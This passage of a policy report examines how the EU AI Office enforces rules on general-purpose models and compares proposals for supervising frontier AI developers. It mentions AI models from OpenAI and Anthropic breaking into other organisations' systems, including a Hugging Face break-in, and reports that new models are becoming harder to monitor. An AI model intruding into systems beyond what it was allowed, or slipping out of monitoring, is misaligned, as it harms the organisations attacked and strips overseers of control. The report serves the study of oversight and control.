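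Other sources of information depend less on a developer's candour. The Office has opened channels for whistleblowers, for complaints from the public and for companies that build products on others' models. If a majority of the scientific panel's members vote to issue an alert about a model, the Office must decide within two weeks whether to use its powers. The Office could also follow Black and Baldwin's advice about random inspection. The law lets it evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, which seems to leave room for occasional evaluations that no incident has prompted. These would be most useful if the evaluators looked for behaviour the developer's own tests do not cover. The Office does not have supervisors stationed inside companies, an arrangement that some proposals for frontier developers include.

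### Choosing tools and escalating

The Office has a better range of tools for responding than Defra had. As a step between informal talks and a fine, it can open a structured dialogue in which a provider offers to reduce a risk, and the Commission can then make the offer legally binding. EU competition law has a similar procedure. Christoph thinks the dialogue could produce results without years of litigation, but warns that if the Office accepts vague assurances, providers will conclude that they need not offer more.

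Incident reporting and fines follow regulatory logics that can clash, as Defra's advice and prosecutions did. Black and Baldwin describe two Australian financial regulators, one that supervised firms closely without formal enforcement and one that relied more on deterrence. A local lawyer joked that firms gave information to the first, but when the second asked, "they call their lawyers". Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, found the AI Office very cooperative before August, but that goodwill may not last after the first fine. The Office could promise lower fines to providers that report promptly, though this would somewhat weaken deterrence against the underlying failure.

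The enforcement powers escalate much like the enforcement pyramid. If a provider ignores a request for information, the Commission can issue another and then fine it for not replying. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate the model, demand changes and, as the most severe step, have the model withdrawn from the market.

The sequence is poorly suited to emergencies. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, and nearly five months later the Commission was still assessing replies. That pace is normal for an investigation. Under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases produced a fine in the first year. An AI model that is attacking other companies' computers could do serious damage in that time. The Commission can demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk only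 after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so it cannot easily start with its stronger measures.

The institutional environment also affects how far the Office will escalate. Black and Baldwin observed that regulators need a "political licence" before they can act aggressively, and that UK financial regulators expected hostility if they reined in the banks during the boom. The AI Office faces pressure in both directions. Uuk reports that the New York Times found the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to tighten AI regulation, because they worried about economic and geopolitical costs. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, has complained that enforcement is too weak.

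Formal investigations could also take staff away from other work. Britain's Health and Safety Executive used about 60 per cent of its inspection resources to investigate accidents before prosecutions. If two investigations occupied much of a 40-person unit, the Office would have little time for developers whose models had not yet made the news.

### What signing the code reveals about a developer

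In the year before enforcement began, the Office and the industry prepared to work under a voluntary code of practice, which providers can sign to show how they will meet their duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not. The Commission says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in signatories and that other providers can expect more requests for information.

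These decisions are weak evidence of attitudinal setting, meaning whether a company is cooperative or resistant. A company that expects less scrutiny if it signs has a reason to do so whatever it thinks of the rules. A company that declines may object to particular clauses and still run a careful safety programme, because the Act allows it to comply by other means. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, and both had models that broke into other organisations' systems. These incidents do not show that either company signed in bad faith, but they do show that a signature is a poor substitute for checking a company's controls.

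A developer's attitude may also vary from one task to another. Black and Baldwin describe firms that are secretive when the regulator is looking for problems but compliant once it has found them. The Office could learn more from how quickly a company reports an incident, how complete its answers are and whether it changes its practices afterwards. Willingness to talk is another sign of attitude. Virkkunen said that the August requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had been in close dialogue with some of them. Officials were probably right to save effort where they already had answers, but a provider that is willing to talk may still pose a high risk, which is why Black and Baldwin want a regulator to assess risk and amenability separately.

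### Measuring results and changing the rules

Assessing whether its enforcement works is likely to be the Office's hardest task. It can easily count requests, replies, signatures and fines, but these measure activity, like Defra's patrol days. Its objective is to reduce serious harm from AI, and a year without a disaster might reflect good enforcement, careful developers or luck.

The Commission has begun to collect better evidence. According to Uuk, it has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where these affected the EU and how the companies changed their safety practices afterwards. It has also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Office could use the answers for the kind of check that Black and Baldwin recommend, comparing a developer's predictions before a model's release with what happened over the following year. If the predictions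 repeatedly proved too optimistic, officials would have grounds to give the developer's next assessment less weight.

Regulators should not rely on companies' own measures of success. When Britain's financial regulator asked firms to show that they had sold customers suitable investments, many offered surveys showing that customers were satisfied. The regulator objected that customers often could not judge the advice they had received. A high score on a developer's own safety tests may likewise be poor evidence of safety if the tests leave out the failures that matter to the public.

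Some rules are easier to modify than others. The Act states providers' duties broadly, so a duty to reduce systemic risk can extend to dangers that legislators did not foresee. Officials can revise guidelines and work with providers to update the code, though a provider may decline to sign the new version. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is more vulnerable to model myopia because it is based on the assumption that dangerous abilities require a great deal of computation, and developers may find ways to produce them with less. The scientific panel can partly compensate by alerting the Office to a model that it thinks poses systemic risk.

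The Office cannot remove the research exemption by itself. Black and Baldwin noted that regulators who depend on the EU's legislators for new rules find it hard to respond quickly. Recent experience is a little more encouraging. The Commission proposed a package of amendments in November 2025. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* that by August 2026 legislators had postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and banned AI systems that generate sexual content showing people without their consent. Nine months is fast for European legislation, but an amendment on laboratory testing would impose new costs on developers, so they would have more reason to oppose it than they had to oppose a delay.

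## Proposals to supervise frontier AI developers

Supervision means continuing oversight by officials who can obtain internal information and have discretion to act on it. Governments have supervised banks this way for about a century, and several writers want them to do the same for frontier AI developers. AI supervisors would see much more than the AI Office, which relies mainly on companies' reports and answers to its questions. Some of these proposals draw on responsive regulation, but very few draw on Baldwin and Black.

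### What Black carried over to AI

Julia Black and Andrew Murray, her colleague at the London School of Economics, argued in *Regulating AI and Machine Learning* (2019) that governments mishandled the internet after 1995. Legislators dealt with copyright and hate speech piecemeal and did not regulate the industry's structure, so a few platforms set the rules through private contracts. Black and Murray saw AI going the same way, with ethics codes taking the place of law, and doubted the codes would work because AI developers have no licensing body or long-standing professional norms.

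Black and Murray propose analysing any regulatory system through six elements: goals and values, individual behaviour, organisations, knowledge, tools, and trust and legitimacy. In a note, they say the scheme develops several earlier works, including Baldwin and Black's 2008 article, and it keeps much of that article. They still want regulators to study companies' incentives and inner workings, and to examine their own organisations. They warn that leaving AI to existing agencies could produce a patchwork with "conflicting goals and logics". Like Baldwin and Black, they decline to offer a menu of solutions.

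But the five enforcement tasks are gone, and performance is no longer a separate element. It is now covered mainly by one question, in a long list about tools, on how and when someone should evaluate the regulation. This is a loss because the AI Office will find it hard to measure its own results.

Black and Murray suggest that how strict an AI regulator should be depends on who bears the risk and whether money can compensate for the harm. They do not design the regulator itself.

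| | Money can compensate | Money cannot compensate |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals bear the risk | Liability after the harm, as with faulty products | Licensing and continued monitoring, as with medicines |
| The whole system bears the risk | Rules in advance as well as compensation, as with payment systems | Tight control of development as well as use, as with nuclear power |

A model that could help someone make a biological weapon belongs in the bottom right corner. A regulator following this scheme would control how companies develop such a model, whereas the EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing before release.

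### Few proposals cite the framework

Few works cite the 2008 article directly. Black and Murray do, and *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) lists it with Ayres and Braithwaite's book in a bibliography of eleven works, none of which is about frontier developers. Other writers cite Baldwin and Black's later work. Fry cites their 2010 article, and *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites that article and two later ones as background on risk-based regulation.

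*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) cites Ayres and Braithwaite's book on the older theory, responsive regulation. In a regulatory market, companies buy oversight from private supervisors licensed by the government. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites the same book, but not Baldwin and Black, when explaining why a supervisor needs the power to order a stop.

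Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, and Michael Bennett, in an essay that builds on Wills's work, cite neither Ayres and Braithwaite nor Baldwin and Black. Both base a similar design on bank supervision. Bank supervisors have long escalated from informal advice towards revoking a bank's licence, so the resemblance is not evidence that either writer took the idea from Ayres and Braithwaite.

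### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues ask how specific a regulator's requirements should be. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, while an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle. For AI, a principle might say that frontier systems should be safe and secure, and a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities using a set protocol. Officials can easily check compliance with a rule, but rules quickly become outdated, and companies learn to meet them without serving their purpose, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions. Principles last longer and leave room for better methods, but officials have to judge each case, and a company cannot be sure in advance that it has complied.

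"From Principles to Rules: A Regulatory Approach for Frontier AI" recommends that governments start mainly with principles, make sure that regulators and third parties closely watch how developers apply them, and urgently build up expertise. The requirements would probably become more specific as people learned which safety practices work. This order reflects how little anyone yet knows about AI safety and is not a general law of regulation, since US nuclear regulation moved from detailed rules towards principles.

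Schuett and colleagues state the seven assumptions their proposal depends on. One is that developers are best placed to invent safety practices. Another is that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, so they need close oversight. The most doubtful assumption is that regulators with limited expertise are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. This is plausible when a company's safety argument has an obvious flaw, but much less plausible when officials must decide whether a clean test result means that the model is harmless or that the test was poor. Schuett and colleagues accept that a regime with more rules may be better if the assumptions fail.

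### Supervisors with access and discretion

Wills would give officials better means of making these judgements. Supervision, in this account, combines access to information with discretion over how to act on it. Supervisors can read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at every level without opening a formal investigation. Legislators would forbid companies to train models using more than a certain amount of computing power unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors would start by collecting regular reports and spreading good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, demand changes or, in an extreme case, revoke the licence. They would also find out about powerful models that a company was using internally but had not announced.

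Supervision gives officials a dangerous amount of discretion, so Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, allows it only under three conditions: no other form of regulation can achieve the objective, the objective matters more than the risks of that discretion, and supervision could actually achieve the objective. Wills concludes that frontier AI meets all three. The first is the hardest to establish because governments have barely tried the alternatives, and the EU has had enforcement powers over frontier models only since August 2026. The argument is strongest for dangers that arise inside a company, where officials who wait for a product or a lawsuit would act too late.

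Wills also lists ways supervision could go wrong. Officials might act arbitrarily or block useful products, and companies might not know what officials expected of them. Hackers might attack the supervisor to get at companies' secrets. The supervisor's job might grow until it distracted staff from the most serious risks. Capture is another danger, and a particularly difficult one in this industry.

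Bennett thinks supervisors' continuous attention and close knowledge of one company matter more than where they sit, though people often imagine AI regulators working in developers' offices, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. The teams spent most of their time reading frequent reports from the bank and occasionally examined one topic in depth. An AI supervisor could likewise start by reviewing a developer's risk management, and repeat a safety test itself only when the result was surprising.

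Regulators can supervise companies this closely only when there are few of them, and Bennett counts between three and six US developers at the frontier. At the Federal Reserve's ratio, six developers would need 90 to 120 supervisors, two to three times the staff of the AI Office's safety unit. Bennett expects the most serious dangers to arise during development, when companies use their newest models for their own research, so officials who concentrate on product launches would miss them.

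Banks and reactors are imperfect comparisons for AI developers. Nuclear engineers have an accepted measure of how often a reactor core is likely to suffer damage, but nobody has an agreed measure of how safe an AI model is. Bennett regards the lack of such a measure as a reason to prefer flexible supervision to fixed rules, but it is also a reason to doubt that supervisors would know whether they were succeeding.

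### A supervisor who can order a stop

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to the company on the same terms as employees, and cited bank supervision as a model. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same commitment. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but argue that it leaves out what makes bank supervision work. A bank cannot stop its supervisor's pay after a disagreement. The supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, in steps known in advance, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. Evaluators whom a company invites in can examine its work and publish what they find, but they have no power to stop anything the company does.

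Drawing on Ayres and Braithwaite, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company can ignore warnings if it knows that no order to stop will follow. They would therefore let a supervisor stop a developer from starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment. Before ordering a stop, the supervisor would take the concern to a named senior person at the company, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. All the participating developers would pay into a common fund for supervision, so that none paid its own supervisors.

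A regulator's powers are not enough if it does not use them. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had expressed concern about the bank for years, but it never used its most severe powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

The proposal's weak point is that the power to stop a project would at first come from a contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that American bank supervision also began by agreement, when the New York clearing house examined its member banks and expelled those that failed. But they concede that a developer facing a stop on years of work could withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad. By their own reasoning, a stop that a company can escape is not very credible, which also weakens the warnings that precede it. They expect lasting oversight to need legislation. For now, they ask developers only to publish information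 such as who can stop a project and how long checking takes.

They support the design mainly with analogies. They collected fifty older institutions, including football referees and bank stress tests, but say that these illustrate the principles and do not show that the arrangements would work for AI. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in its adoption.

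### What the designs leave out

Baldwin and Black's five additions reveal different gaps in each design. The comparison is this report's own.

Wills and Bennett are the most convincing on attitudinal setting. A team that stays with one developer can learn its culture, and the promise of lighter oversight gives the developer a reason to be candid. Rosenbacke and colleagues focus more on employees, and would keep the names of staff who object to a decision out of public records so that a junior engineer could object without suffering for it. But they put the same three questions to every organisation and do not explain how a supervisor should treat a careless developer differently from a hostile one. Schuett and colleagues recognise that rules can encourage box-ticking, and that principles let a regulator take a company's record into account.

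Rosenbacke and colleagues say the most about the institutional environment. Each developer can slow its own work but not its rivals', and investors have bet heavily on speed. Wills deals with officials' pay, expertise and security but says little about politics. A government that wants a developer's data centres, or depends on its models, may not let a supervisor revoke the developer's licence. Schuett and colleagues deliberately leave out international questions, although a developer could respond to strict national rules by moving abroad.

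The proposals pay less attention to clashes of regulatory logic. Wills's supervisors would both advise and punish developers, a combination that lost Defra the farmers' cooperation. Schuett and colleagues do not choose between fines, licences, liability and other ways of enforcing their principles, so readers cannot tell which tools would conflict. Rosenbacke and colleagues anticipate one conflict. Managers who fear personal blame may choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. They propose judging how a manager reached a decision rather than how it turned out.

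All the designs allow for change. Schuett and colleagues centre their plan on it, and the kind of supervisors Wills describes could shift their attention without waiting for new legislation.

Performance sensitivity is the most serious omission. None of Schuett and colleagues' three recommendations or seven assumptions addresses how a regulator would find out whether its oversight reduces harm. Wills describes how supervisors would learn about developers but not how anyone would assess the supervisors' own performance. Bennett mentions that the Federal Reserve evaluates its supervision of each bank every year, a useful practice, but does not say how an AI supervisor should define success.

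Rosenbacke and colleagues come closest to a measure. They want developers to publish how long each new generation of models takes to build and how long an independent team takes to check it. They also want to know whether a company starts on the next generation before anyone has resolved the problems found in the last. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic behind the Hugging Face break-in in May 2026, but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Shortening such delays would be a real achievement for a supervisor. But Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a long review can still be a bad one. A supervisor could add a more direct test by asking a second team to re-examine a random sample of the decisions it had approved and counting the serious problems the first team had missed.

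### Protecting supervisors from capture

Close supervision makes regulatory capture more likely. Developers can pay far more than governments, so officials may hope to work for the company they supervise. Officials who spend every day with its engineers may also come to see risks as the engineers do. Discretion makes it easy for officials to be lenient, and the confidentiality that encourages companies to share information also hides that leniency from the public. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that supervisors will depend on developers for access and for the expertise to interpret what they see.

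Bennett takes a list of safeguards from Wills's article. Agencies can move supervisors to a different company at least every five years and make them wait several years before joining a company they oversaw. They can examine one issue across several developers at once, let other organisations review their work, and appoint someone to argue against the prevailing view. Governments can also divide supervision among overlapping agencies.

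Each safeguard has a drawback. In five years, an official could watch several generations of models from the same company before moving on, but faster rotation would sacrifice the knowledge that makes a dedicated team worth having. A long waiting period would deter the specialists a supervisor most needs, since many will expect to return to industry. Overlapping agencies may send a developer conflicting instructions, as the agencies in Baldwin and Black's Defra study could.

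Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying supervisors from the common fund, and recording and reviewing their decisions not to act. Recording and reviewing inaction is especially promising because a captured official usually does harm by doing nothing, which normally leaves no trace. A written reason for each decision to let a risky project continue would give reviewers something to check. Capture would remain a danger, but with these safeguards it is a reason to design supervision carefully, not to reject it. Companies have at least as much influence over evaluators they arrange themselves as they would over these supervisors.

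### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

Most of these proposals include several steps between an initial inquiry and a ban. The United States took a different course in June 2026. An executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis from October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the result as licensing in practice.

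The application of responsive regulation and Baldwin and Black's additions to this episode is again this report's own. Ayres and Braithwaite expected that an agency whose only sanction was drastic would hardly ever use it. The Commerce Department did use one, so developers now have good reason to take the threat seriously. But for escalation to work, a company also needs to know what will trigger the next step and how to avoid it. A voluntary scheme that disclaims licensing gives little warning of a forced withdrawal. With published intermediate steps, such as a formal warning or a temporary limit on who may use a model, officials could have responded to a narrower concern without removing the models. OpenAI's restricted release suggests that such steps were feasible, although it came about through an informal request.

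Voluntary access and export controls also follow regulatory logics that can clash. If a developer fears that giving officials early access could lead to a ban, it has a reason to show them as little as possible, whether or not the two were connected in Anthropic's case.

The government was right to begin with a severe measure if officials had good evidence of imminent and serious harm. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether they did, because the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information. The models' return after 19 days could mean either that Anthropic had fixed a dangerous fault or that the fault had never justified a ban.
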